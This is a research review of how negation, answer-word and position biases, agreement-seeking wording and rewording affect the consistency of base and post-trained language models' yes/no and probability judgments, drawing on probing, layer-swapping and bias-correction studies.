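The way a model completes an unfinished sentence can be a poor guide to what it takes to be true. Writers often use "not" to deny something that readers might expect, and a text predictor reproduces this pattern. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) report that the base model LLaMA 2 70B, given "The city of Paris is not in", gives "France" the highest probability among countries. They also measured the correlation between the truth of statements about cities and the log-probability that the model gave to their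 text. It was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones, so the model tended to give false negated statements a higher probability than true ones.

A true/false question largely avoids this problem, because the model sees the finished statement and only has to judge it. Laubrock used Marks and Tegmark's statements for such a test. It consisted of 748 pairs, each with a true negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and a false one that names the right country. These are the values of d′, which can't exceed 4.54 with this number of pairs:

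| Model | Base version | Final post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 (low answer mass) | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 (low answer mass) | 4.54 |

The base models differ widely. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 gave true statements higher log-odds of "True" than false ones in every comparison. OLMo 2 did so in about 71% of comparisons, based on its d′ of 0.80, and Apertus in about 27%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The Gemma 3 base models gave "True" and "False" only 18% and 25% of their probability, so their values are not very informative.

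OLMo 2 and Apertus both separated true from false geography statements almost perfectly when the statements didn't contain "not", with a d′ of at least 4.38. They did worse on negated statements, especially when Laubrock put the statement before the question instead of after it. In that order, the base model's d′ on negated statements fell to −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus.

Qwen3's perfect score is surprising given its 56% accuracy on negated completions. A general bias towards "True" or "False" doesn't affect d′, but word associations would have lowered it, as they did in Apertus. Qwen3 evidently handles negation correctly when it judges a statement, even though it often fails to when it completes one.

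Like Apertus, OLMo 2 answered "False" to almost every negated statement. If the two models are biased against calling any negated sentence true, an opinion survey could give misleading results. Suppose a base model has no view on eating meat and gives "Eating meat is wrong" log-odds of 0, but the bias lowers "Eating meat is not wrong" to −2. The stance part is then 1, as if the model leaned towards calling it wrong. But "Eating meat is right" and its negation would also give 1. Unlike a general bias towards "yes", a bias against "not" changes the stance part. Researchers can detect this error by also testing the opposite claim, or by reversing the claim without the word "not".

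### Truth or association?

Low scores on negated statements could mean that a model never computes whether they are true, or that it does but its answer doesn't reflect the result. To distinguish these cases, Laubrock used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as truth, from a model's internal states. The probes read the state of the last prompt token, two thirds of the way up the network, and perfectly separated true from false negated statements in all six base models, including Apertus. Laubrock concludes that the models had combined the fact with the negation, but that some of them didn't use the result in their answers.

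This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The probes were trained only on negated statements, which are true exactly when the city isn't in the country named. A probe can therefore get a perfect score on them without any information about "not", by checking whether the city and country belong together and giving the opposite answer.

A harder test is to train a probe on affirmative statements and apply it to negated ones. A probe that detects truth should still work, while one that detects whether the city and country belong together should get the negated statements backwards. In Laubrock's test, the probes got them backwards for the base models of both OLMo 2 (d′ = −1.28) and Apertus (d′ = −1.43). At this point in the network, then, true and false affirmative statements are separated largely by association. The Apertus base model's answers were also reversed, which is consistent with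 this, although Laubrock didn't check whether the answers and the probe agreed statement by statement.

Marks and Tegmark found that a base model, LLaMA 2 13B, represents association and truth differently. They recorded its internal states for true and false statements and looked for the direction in which the two groups differ. In the early layers, the directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite. Further up they were at right angles, and in the later layers they aligned.

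Bürger and colleagues (2024) explain such patterns with two directions, one for truth in general and one that depends on whether the statement is negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the calculation. It starts from the average internal states for four groups of statements: affirmative and true (AT), affirmative and false (AF), negated and true (NT), and negated and false (NF). Subtracting the averages gives a truth direction for each kind of sentence:

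$$t_A = \overline{AT} - \overline{AF} \qquad t_N = \overline{NT} - \overline{NF}$$

The general direction and the polarity direction are then, up to a scaling factor,

$$t_G = \frac{t_A + t_N}{2} \qquad t_P = \frac{t_A - t_N}{2}$$

This resembles the split of log-odds into a stance part and a common part, applied to internal states. Moving along either direction means "more true" for affirmative sentences, but for negated sentences the general direction still means "more true" while the polarity direction means "more false", which is how association behaves in the statements about cities.

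The split also explains the three stages in LLaMA 2. Multiplying out the definitions gives

$$t_A \cdot t_N = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

The left side is negative when the two truth directions point in opposite ways, zero when they are at right angles and positive when they roughly align. The general direction must therefore start out weaker than the polarity direction, then equal it and then become stronger. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the strength of both directions layer by layer and found the same change in the middle layers. It concludes that the pair of directions is a stage in how models process a sentence rather than a fixed feature of how they represent truth.

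If so, whether a probe carries over from affirmative to negated statements should depend on how well the model has learned to separate truth from association. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which examines base and post-trained Llama models, proposes that the model matters more than the type of probe. Laubrock's results support this. With the same procedure, the value for Apertus rose from −1.43 in the base model to +3.05 after the first stage of post-training. For OLMo 2, it rose from −1.28 to +0.69.

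### What fine-tuning repairs

That first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. It also improved the answers to negated statements, raising d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to the maximum of 4.54 in Apertus. The later stages of post-training did not improve them further.

Because a base model and its fine-tuned version have the same structure, Laubrock could combine the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other. Both OLMo 2 and Apertus have 32 layers. When the bottom 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned version, the combined models still judged negated statements well. When the bottom 16 came from the base model, the improvement from fine-tuning disappeared. The changes that matter are therefore mainly in layers 9 to 16, well before the layers that determine the answer word.

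Laubrock then copied internal states from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's states at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the improved encoding. The result held even when the statement came before the question, so the improved encoding didn't depend on the model processing the question first.

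In Apertus, copying the statement's states never transferred more than 23%. Copying the states after the statement, where the prompt asks for a one-word answer, transferred 96% at layer 10. This looks more like a model that has the information and learns to use it, but the experiment can't establish that. The states after the statement already include information gathered from it in lower layers, so copying them shows where the difference is present, but it may have been computed elsewhere.

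If the base model of OLMo 2 doesn't encode negated statements properly, a researcher can't recover its judgment of them by interpreting its answers more cleverly. A researcher may be able to recover more from Apertus.

Laubrock also searched the fine-tuning data for a possible cause. OLMo 2's data contains 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, among about 940,000 conversations. Apertus's data contains about 2,300 such requests, estimated from a sample. These requests may have taught the models to use the negation, but nobody has tested this by removing them and repeating the training. The data also includes many mathematical and reasoning tasks, which could have had the same effect.

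The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already had perfect scores, so post-training had nothing to fix. Laubrock presumes that their pretraining data contained text resembling instructions. If that's right, the scores partly reflect assistant-style training before post-training, and these models are poor guides to what a model learns from ordinary text. Post-training can also lower scores, as OLMo 3's final version scored 3.80, down from 4.54.

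### Repeated answers in post-trained models

Post-training hasn't solved the problem for open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight post-trained models ordinary questions and negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions they had answered correctly without the negation, the models repeated the original answer ("Madrid" in this example) in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

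Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake, which could account for part of the high rates. But Yoon and colleagues found signs of a real weakness in six models with downloadable weights. The more confident these models had been in an answer, the more likely they were to repeat it, as one would expect if "not" lowers the original answer's probability by only a limited amount.

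In the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, one attention head helps retrieve the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". When the model successfully changed its answer, the share of this head's attention on those words fell from 36% to 9%. When it repeated the original answer, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. In those cases, as in the base models with "frog" and "dog", the negation had an effect, but it was too small to change the answer.

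Yoon and colleagues used this finding to train Gemma 3 12B further, with a method that requires a larger shift away from an answer when the model was more confident in it. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the question type used in training, and from 47% to 85% on other types.

Before this extra training, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer in about half of all cases, yet the post-trained version in Laubrock's test ordered the negated statements perfectly. Similarly, the Qwen3 base model judged negated statements perfectly but completed only slightly more than half of the negated sentences correctly. A poor score on completions or open questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's yes/no judgments ignore "not".

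## How much of a contradiction comes from the answer words themselves?

Even a model that handles "not" perfectly can contradict itself in a yes/no test, because the answer words themselves introduce biases. If a prompt describes a moral dilemma and ends with "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", a "no" may mean that the model disapproves. But the model may also answer "no" because it favours that word, because it tends to reject whatever a question proposes, or because "no" is the last option in the prompt.

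When the question is reversed to "Do you oppose this?", a model that disapproves should switch from "no" to "yes". If it answers "no" again, something other than its stance is influencing the answer. A preference for the word "no", a tendency to reject and a preference for the last option would all produce this result, so the reversal can't distinguish between them.

### Changing the question, the order and the labels together

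*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) divides the common part further by varying several features of the prompt in every combination. The paper and the formula with θ and m come from the same project on moral dilemmas.

The simplest version has four prompts. The question asks whether the model approves or opposes, and the options appear as "yes or no" or "no or yes". Here is how often an invented model might answer "yes", averaged over many dilemmas:

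| | "yes or no" | "no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 25% | 45% |
| Do you oppose? | 5% | 25% |

Huang's scale runs from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"), so 25% becomes −0.5. Three averages then separate the effects:

- The average of all four cells is −0.5. Stance and position cancel in it, so it shows the pull of "no" itself.
- The columns average −0.7 and −0.3. Half the difference, −0.2, is the effect of position, here a pull towards the last option.
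- The rows average −0.3 and −0.7. Half the difference, 0.2, is the stance, a slight tendency to approve.

A researcher who used only the usual order, "yes or no", would find an average of −0.7 and might conclude that the model strongly tends to reject things. This apparent bias is the sum of the −0.5 and the −0.2.

The −0.5 still mixes a bias towards the word "no" with a bias towards negative verdicts, because "no" always expresses a negative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters. Half of the prompts define "A" as yes and "B" as no, and the other half reverse this. Combined with the two questions and the two orders, this gives eight prompts. A model biased towards the letter "B" picks it whatever it means. A model biased towards negative verdicts picks whichever letter means "no", both when the question says "approve" and when it says "oppose".

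Huang tested ten frontier models, all post-trained, on 20 dilemmas, running 1.35 million trials across 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Nineteen of the dilemmas came word for word from a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which had found a yes/no bias in language models but not in people. The main results use 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

### Attached to a word or to a verdict?

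Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had an apparent bias of −0.91. In the usual order, it answered "yes" to only about 5% of the questions, whereas a consistent model would have answered "yes" to half. The word accounted for −0.70 of the bias and the position for −0.21. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.74, with −0.40 from the word and −0.34 from the position.

With "A" and "B" as the answers, the attachment to a verdict was only 0.04 in both models, so they evidently had no general tendency to reject what the question proposed. The Sonnet 4.5 figure comes from just 11 dilemmas, because many of its answers didn't fit the required format. Using letters also introduced a bias of about −0.40 towards "B" in Sonnet 4.5.

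Results from two smaller post-trained models with downloadable weights are further evidence that the particular word matters. Qwen3.6 35B had almost no pull towards either word in English, but a pull of −0.67 towards the German "nein". Nemotron 3 Nano favoured "no" in English but "oui" in French, which a general tendency to say no wouldn't explain.

GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite pattern. With "yes" and "no" as the answers, the combined effect of word and verdict was −0.03, so it looked unbiased. With letters, its attachment to the positive verdict was 0.42, meaning it chose the letter for "yes" about 71% of the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini had smaller attachments, between 0.22 and 0.32, with little or no reasoning. Luna may have a bias towards the word "no" that cancels the attachment in the yes/no format, or the attachment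 may arise only when letters replace the words. The yes/no prompts can't distinguish these explanations because the word and the verdict always change together.

The result for Luna also depends on how the question is reversed. "Approve" and "oppose" aren't exact opposites, and someone without a view could answer "no" to both. Huang therefore repeated the experiment on three models with a fully rewritten question about the opposite course of action. Luna's attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. In the yes/no format, Luna also showed a combined pull of −0.29 towards "no". The apparent bias grew slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (to −0.96) and considerably for Claude Haiku 4.5 (to −0.94). The evidence that the wording and layout of the answers influence the Claude models is therefore stronger than the evidence for a hidden attachment in Luna.

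In most of the Claude and GPT models that Huang compared, reasoning before answering largely removed the extra effect of real yes/no words over arbitrary labels. In Sonnet 4.5, this difference fell from 0.37 to −0.01. When a researcher reads only a base model's next-token probabilities, the model generates no reasoning that could reduce the effect.

### Using the design on a base model

Huang's prompts are instructions, such as "Answer ONLY with yes or no". To test a base model, a researcher would have to rewrite each one as a text that ends in "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the answer words. This seems to be a reasonable substitute for sampling, because the token probabilities of the two models with downloadable weights closely matched how often they gave each answer.

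The experiment would need to measure the answer mass, the total probability the model gives to the allowed answers, in all eight versions. If a base model gave 90% of its probability to "yes" and "no" but only 20% to the letters, a difference between the formats could reflect how well each one elicits an answer. Example questions in the prompt would raise the answer mass but can introduce new biases, so the examples would also need to balance the answers, orders and labels.

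It would also make sense to calculate the effects from log-odds, which can still reveal a further effect of position when a model already answers "no" nearly every time.

### Yes-bias in base models

*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) used simpler tests to compare eight base models with their post-trained versions. One set tested general knowledge with questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" The other set gave context before each question: "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" In both sets, "yes" was correct for exactly half of the questions, so answering "yes" or "no" more than half the time indicated a bias.

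Without examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on the general-knowledge questions, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no" on the questions with context. Models from the same family leaned the same way, whether base or post-trained. The base models were more biased than the post-trained ones on average, by 0.04 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A general preference for "yes" or "no", which might come from one word being more common in the pretraining text, explains little of the bias in models' answers. Bhatt and Ivanova measured each model's preference between the two words when the prompt contained no question, then subtracted it from the answers. This removed only about 56% of the average bias in one condition, and in another it produced a bias about twice as large in the opposite direction. Subtracting the average preference on other questions from the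 same set instead brought the bias close to zero.

A follow-up, *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), shows how much such a bias can hide. It covers six base models and their post-trained versions, which all leaned moderately towards "No" on yes/no questions when the prompt included two examples. The correction again subtracts average log-probabilities, estimated from 100 questions with equal numbers of each correct answer. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

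| Questions | Base | Base, corrected | Post-trained | Post-trained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2 | 86.6 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0 | 87.9 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| General knowledge | 79.0 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Knowledge in context | 65.9 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.5 |

On reading comprehension, the base model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions, and its accuracy was barely above chance. After the correction, it was almost as accurate as the post-trained model. Its scores had already separated the questions whose correct answer was yes from those whose correct answer was no, but a constant bias had put most of the scores on the same side of zero.

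The size of the push varies with the model, prompt format and set of questions, so researchers can't measure it once and reuse the result. Bhatt and Ivanova found that only 10% of corrections kept at least 80% of their improvement when transferred to another model from the same family. The figure was also 10% for another prompt format, and 22% for another set of questions.

### Questions that invite agreement

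The wording of the question can also favour one answer. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many models answer "Yes" more often when a question contains an expression that seeks agreement. Swapping a word for its antonym, which reverses the question without adding "not", was particularly likely to make answers inconsistent. An example is asking whether a shop is closed instead of open. Their analysis suggests that some of these tendencies are present in pretrained models and that post-training doesn't fully remove them.

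A single word can change how often a model agrees. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test of 45 models, presumably post-trained, on 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Each model gets a neutral question and a version like "Luna is the better choice, right?", and the test includes a version for each name so that a real preference cancels out. Across the models, the effect of adding "right?" ranged from 32 percentage points more agreement to 32 points less.

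*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared "right?" with "maybe?" in 106 models. "Maybe?" got more agreement in 103 of them, by 27 points on average. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user wrote "right?" and 14 points more often when the user wrote "maybe?". Part of this gap is legitimate, because "maybe" changes the claim. A model can accept that Luna might be a good choice and deny that it is the better one without contradicting itself.

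People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content (acquiescence), but language models don't reliably show this bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found a bias towards "no" in English, German and Polish, even when "no" signalled agreement. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues) also reports a bias towards negative answers on complex reasoning tasks.

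Not all models are biased in the same direction, though. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models, apparently all post-trained, on inferences such as whether "probably" implies "might". They measured bias as accuracy on questions where "Yes" is correct minus accuracy where "No" is correct. The bias was 0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B and −0.66 for one of the small Gemma 4 models. The models with the strongest biases also did badly on questions without negation, so negation can't have been the only cause.

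Hasan and colleagues also compared different ways of asking the same thing. Average accuracy was 71% for "Is it true that...?", 58% for "Is it false that...?" and 29% for "Does it not follow that...?" In a direct comparison, accuracy was 52% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 34% on questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy dropped from 79% to 18% because its share of "Yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%.

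This drop may reflect English usage more than the model's logic. "Is it not correct that he might come?" often means "Surely he might come?", and a person who agrees would say "yes", which the scoring counts as wrong. Some of the weakest models, which gave nearly the same answer to everything, showed no such drop. For testing a base model, "Is it false that...?" is safer because it is much less likely to sound like a request for agreement.

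### Contradictions without "not" or "no"

If answer words and negation caused all contradictions, removing both should eliminate the contradictions. Imel and Qi tested this by having three small post-trained models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B) write a probability instead of answering "yes" or "no".

The models played agents in a simulation of how opinions spread. Each agent saw a claim, its own previous probability and its neighbours' probabilities, and returned a new one. Imel and Qi took 2,304 such situations from a simulation with Qwen, negated the claim and subtracted each probability from 1, so 0.7 became 0.3. Consistent answers to the two versions would add up to 1, but Qwen's added up to 1.18 on average. When the prompt also included the original source of information about the claim, the average fell to 0.89, which a constant habit of giving high probabilities can't explain.

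These claims still contained negations, so Imel and Qi also built 24 miniature worlds with exactly two possible outcomes. In one, a token is either red or blue, and they asked each model for the probability of "the token is red" and, in a separate request, "the token is blue". Neither statement contains "not", and the answer is a number. All three models still gave inconsistent probabilities. The average discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by paraphrasing the same outcome.

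Imel and Qi then replaced the second outcome with an explicit negation, such as "the token is not red". This increased the discrepancy in Qwen and Llama but reduced it in Gemma. Difficulty with negation can therefore add to the discrepancy but can't be its only cause.

A paraphrase leaves all the numbers in the prompt unchanged, but switching from red to blue changes the agent's previous probability and every neighbour's report. Some of the larger discrepancy after switching colours may come from handling those numbers badly, which makes the comparison with paraphrase less clear. The failures were concentrated in a minority of cases. When the prompt stated which outcome had occurred, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs were perfectly consistent. The average discrepancy of 0.17 implies that the other 73 pairs had sums that differed from one by about 0.67 on average.

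Randomness did not cause Qwen's failures. In a follow-up that used six of the worlds and stated the outcome, Qwen returned the same number all 80 times for each request. Reminding the models that exactly one outcome must be true made Gemma more consistent, but increased Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1 when the prompt didn't state the outcome.

Imel and Qi also tried a simple repair that averages the two answers after converting them to the same outcome. If q₀ is the probability for red and q₁ the probability for blue, the repaired probability for red is

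$$R = \frac{q_0 + (1 - q_1)}{2}$$

Suppose a model gives 0.80 to red and 0.38 to blue, which add up to 1.18. The repair averages 0.80 with 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, giving 0.71 for red and leaving 0.29 for blue, so the two sum to one by construction. For a single pair of answers, the repair also removes the δ²/4 of average Brier loss caused by the inconsistency.

The repaired answer can still be worse than one of the originals. When Imel and Qi fed the answers back into the simulation, the repair reduced the loss averaged over the two wordings in all three models, but in the final round it beat the better wording only in Gemma. Llama's unrepaired loss was 0.07 with one wording and 0.35 with the other, so averaging mixed good answers with much worse ones.

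## Do base models keep their answer when a question is reworded?

Rewording a question is an easier test than negating it because the model only has to repeat its answer. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore gets a perfect score. Studies disagree about whether base models or post-trained models are more consistent, and much of the disagreement may come from how they measure consistency.

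### An early test with facts

BERT-large's pairwise agreement of 61.1% was measured on a dataset called ParaRel. Elazar and colleagues built it by collecting 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations, such as the one between a person and their birthplace. They took some patterns from existing collections, found others by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and wrote the rest themselves. Each relation has 2 to 20 patterns.

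To test a model, the researchers put a name into every pattern for a relation and had the model fill in the missing word. The model could choose only from answers that occur in the data for that relation, which made the task easier. For Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, BERT-large correctly chose Amsterdam after "was born in", but it chose Madagascar after "is native to" and Luxembourg for a third pattern.

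The 61.1% is an average over 31 relations that allow only one correct answer, and agreement varied widely between them. It was 92% for the capitals of countries and 44% for the owners of companies and other things. Agreement was also higher for facts that BERT-large got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than for facts it never got right (48.1%). Agreement was only 78.7% even when two patterns shared their key words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

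Elazar and colleagues then tried to train the inconsistency away in the smaller BERT-base. For each pair of wordings, they penalised the difference between the two distributions over the possible answers, Q_n and Q_m:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{n<m} \left[ D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \right] + \mathcal{L}_{MLM}$$

The last term is BERT's ordinary training objective, filling in missing words, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others:

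| BERT-base | Agreement | Accuracy | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Trained with both terms | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Trained without the penalty | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Trained with the penalty alone | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

The improvement carried over to relations that BERT hadn't seen in this training, but almost half of it came from training on the ParaRel sentences alone. The last row shows the risk of optimising only for consistency. Without a training objective to keep its answers accurate, BERT became far more consistent, but its accuracy fell well below the 24.4% of a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

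### Base models on questions of value

Moore and colleagues ran a similar test on models newer than BERT, a small model from 2018. They used questions of value, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, instead of questions with correct answers, such as where someone was born. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which cover topics that are controversial or uncontroversial in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The set contains just over 8,000 questions, counting rewordings and translations.

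The main comparison covers the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B. Moore and colleagues left out most smaller models because they couldn't answer in the required format. The researchers first gave the base models an example, "Is this a question?", with the answer "yes". They shuffled the options, read the probabilities of the option letters, and converted each answer into support for or opposition to the topic.

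They calculated the divergence between answers to rewordings of one question, and separately between answers to different questions about one topic. On their scale, 0 means identical probabilities and about 0.46 means a complete reversal between two options. These are the results for different questions about one topic, in English and on American topics:

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
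|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People (84 participants) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The base model was more consistent on average than the post-trained model and varied much less from topic to topic. The post-trained model, which resembled the people more closely, scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored roughly 0.1 and 0.2. Moore and colleagues note that the study exaggerates human inconsistency because participants could only answer yes or no, so every change of mind counted as a complete reversal. When they used a measure based only on the chosen answer, the gap between people and models shrank.

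Base models were also generally more consistent than their post-trained versions when questions were reworded, but the paper contradicts itself about Llama 3. A figure caption lists Llama 3 as the exception, but according to the text, its post-trained version was about 33% "less" consistent than the base model, which would fit the general pattern. The same sentence contrasts Llama 3 with "all other chat models", which were more inconsistent than their base versions. That contrast makes sense only if the caption is right, so post-trained Llama 3 was probably more consistent than its base model.

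### Could flat answers explain the result?

The table shows how much probabilities close to 50/50 can lower the divergence on Moore and colleagues' scale, even when a model's preferred answer changes with the wording. Each row describes a hypothetical model that gives one probability of support for half of the wordings and another for the rest.

| Probabilities of support | Divergence | Equals Llama 3 base model's |
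|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0 | 0.46 | – |
| 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.20 | least consistent topic |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.12 | average |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.07 | most consistent topic |

All four invented models support the topic in half of the wordings and oppose it in the other half, yet their scores range from the maximum down to 0.07. The real base model's scores are compatible with the same constant switching, though its probabilities may instead have moved between, for example, 0.95 and 0.80 without ever changing sides. Probabilities near the middle would also explain why it varied so little between topics, since they can't produce a high divergence on any of them.

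Moore and colleagues checked that the models put most of their probability on the option letters, but this doesn't show how the models divided it between the letters. The researchers had a good reason to use probabilities, which distinguish a model that is undecided every time from one that is certain of opposite answers. The paper doesn't establish which description fits the base models, so flat probabilities could still explain their advantage. This is a serious possibility because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found nearly uniform survey answers after balancing the order of the options.

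In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) gave models sentences from medical abstracts, along with five paraphrases of each, and asked which of four kinds of causal claim the sentence makes. The base models, GPT-J and three sizes of Pythia, were close to guessing, with accuracy between 17% and 25%. They spread probability almost evenly across the four answers, with an average entropy (a measure of how even the spread is) of at least 1.32 out of a possible 1.39.

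Across paraphrases, the answer distributions of these base models diverged by less than 0.15, which suggests consistency, but the correlation between them was below 0.2, so the options that one wording slightly favoured did little to predict which options the next would favour. A Qwen 7B model, which the paper calls instruction-tuned although its name includes "base", had the opposite pattern, with a divergence above 0.5 and a correlation above 0.71. Pythia is therefore more consistent than Qwen when ranked by divergence but less consistent when ranked by correlation. Pythia's weak correlation may partly come from a preference for certain positions, because the researchers shuffled the options for each question. A model can also keep the same top choice despite a weak correlation. The paper reports that 60% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model, mostly got the same wrong answer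 across paraphrases.

A model can also be consistent because it always picks the same option. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and tested 34 models, most of them post-trained. On average, 15% to 30% of the questions got more than one answer, depending on the benchmark. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones (0.79).

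The researchers couldn't explain why the small models that changed their answers least were wrong so often, but their accuracy table suggests a possible reason. Three base models, Mistral Nemo and two sizes of BLOOM, have almost exactly the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%, and so do three post-trained models. This is very unlikely unless all six chose the same option number nearly every time, perhaps "1", which the prompt used as its example reply.

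### When the model writes its answer

More recently, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked models for written labels and found no general advantage for base models. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked each model about every post in five ways: whether the model was aligned with the post's viewpoint, favoured it, found it compatible with its usual responses, agreed with it or supported it. Each time, the model could answer with a label for support, opposition, neutrality or uncertainty.

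They tested three base models and their post-trained versions. The table shows how often the five labels agreed, first with all answers included and then without the neutral and "not sure" ones:

| Model | Base, all answers | Post-trained, all answers | Base, sides only | Post-trained, sides only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
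| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

The post-trained Gemma was much less consistent than its base model when all answers were counted, but the two were almost equal once Osman and colleagues excluded milder changes, such as from support to neutral, which contradict the first answer less sharply than a switch to opposition. The post-trained Gemma gave neutral answers 22.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the base model. With the same exclusions, the post-trained Qwen was seven percentage points more consistent than its base model. Llama's base model never gave a neutral answer, so its rise from 56.9% to 70.1% must come from excluding "not sure" answers.

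Unlike answer probabilities, these labels require the model to write text. In Osman and colleagues' test, the model wrote a short summary of the post's position, then a label, then a reason, all in a fixed data format. The label therefore depends partly on the summary, which can differ between the five prompts. It also depends on how well the model follows a long instruction, which base models haven't learned to do.

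A written label also doesn't show how strong the preference is. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a drop in the probability of "support" from 0.52 to 0.48 can reverse the label. On Moore and colleagues' scale, alternating between those values gives a divergence of only about 0.01. When the options are almost equally probable, a model thus tends to look inconsistent if researchers compare labels and consistent if they compare probabilities. This could explain why base models did well in one study and not in the other, although the studies also used different models and questions. Applying both measurements to the same base model and wordings would test this directly.

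The percentages are hard to judge because the paper doesn't say whether agreement is an average over pairs of prompts or the share of posts on which all five labels match. If each label were chosen at random, with support and opposition equally likely, agreement would be 50% by the first definition and about 6% by the second. An agreement of 63% would therefore be modest by the first definition and impressive by the second.

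Another weakness is that none of the five prompts reverses the question, and all list the supportive label first. A model that tends to agree, or to choose the first label, would therefore give more consistent answers across the prompts. Osman and colleagues found that one post-trained model, DictaLM, never opposed any political group in the five countries for which they report results.

They also compared different sizes of post-trained models, including neutral and "not sure" answers:

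| Post-trained family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.4% (1B) | 36.9% (3B) | 62.0% (8B) |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 22.6% (1.5B) | 40.5% (7B) | 46.5% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4% (1B) | 64.2% (4B) | 49.9% (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.8% (3B) | 70.8% (7B) | 54.5% (14B) |

Only the DeepSeek models became steadily more consistent with size. Neutral answers don't explain the drops in Gemma and Qwen, because even with those answers removed, only DeepSeek showed a clear trend with size. The comparison includes no base models, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters, making it smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models in Moore and colleagues' study.

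### When do two wordings ask the same thing?

All of these scores assume that the rewordings preserve the meaning. If they don't, a model with a perfectly stable view can look inconsistent.

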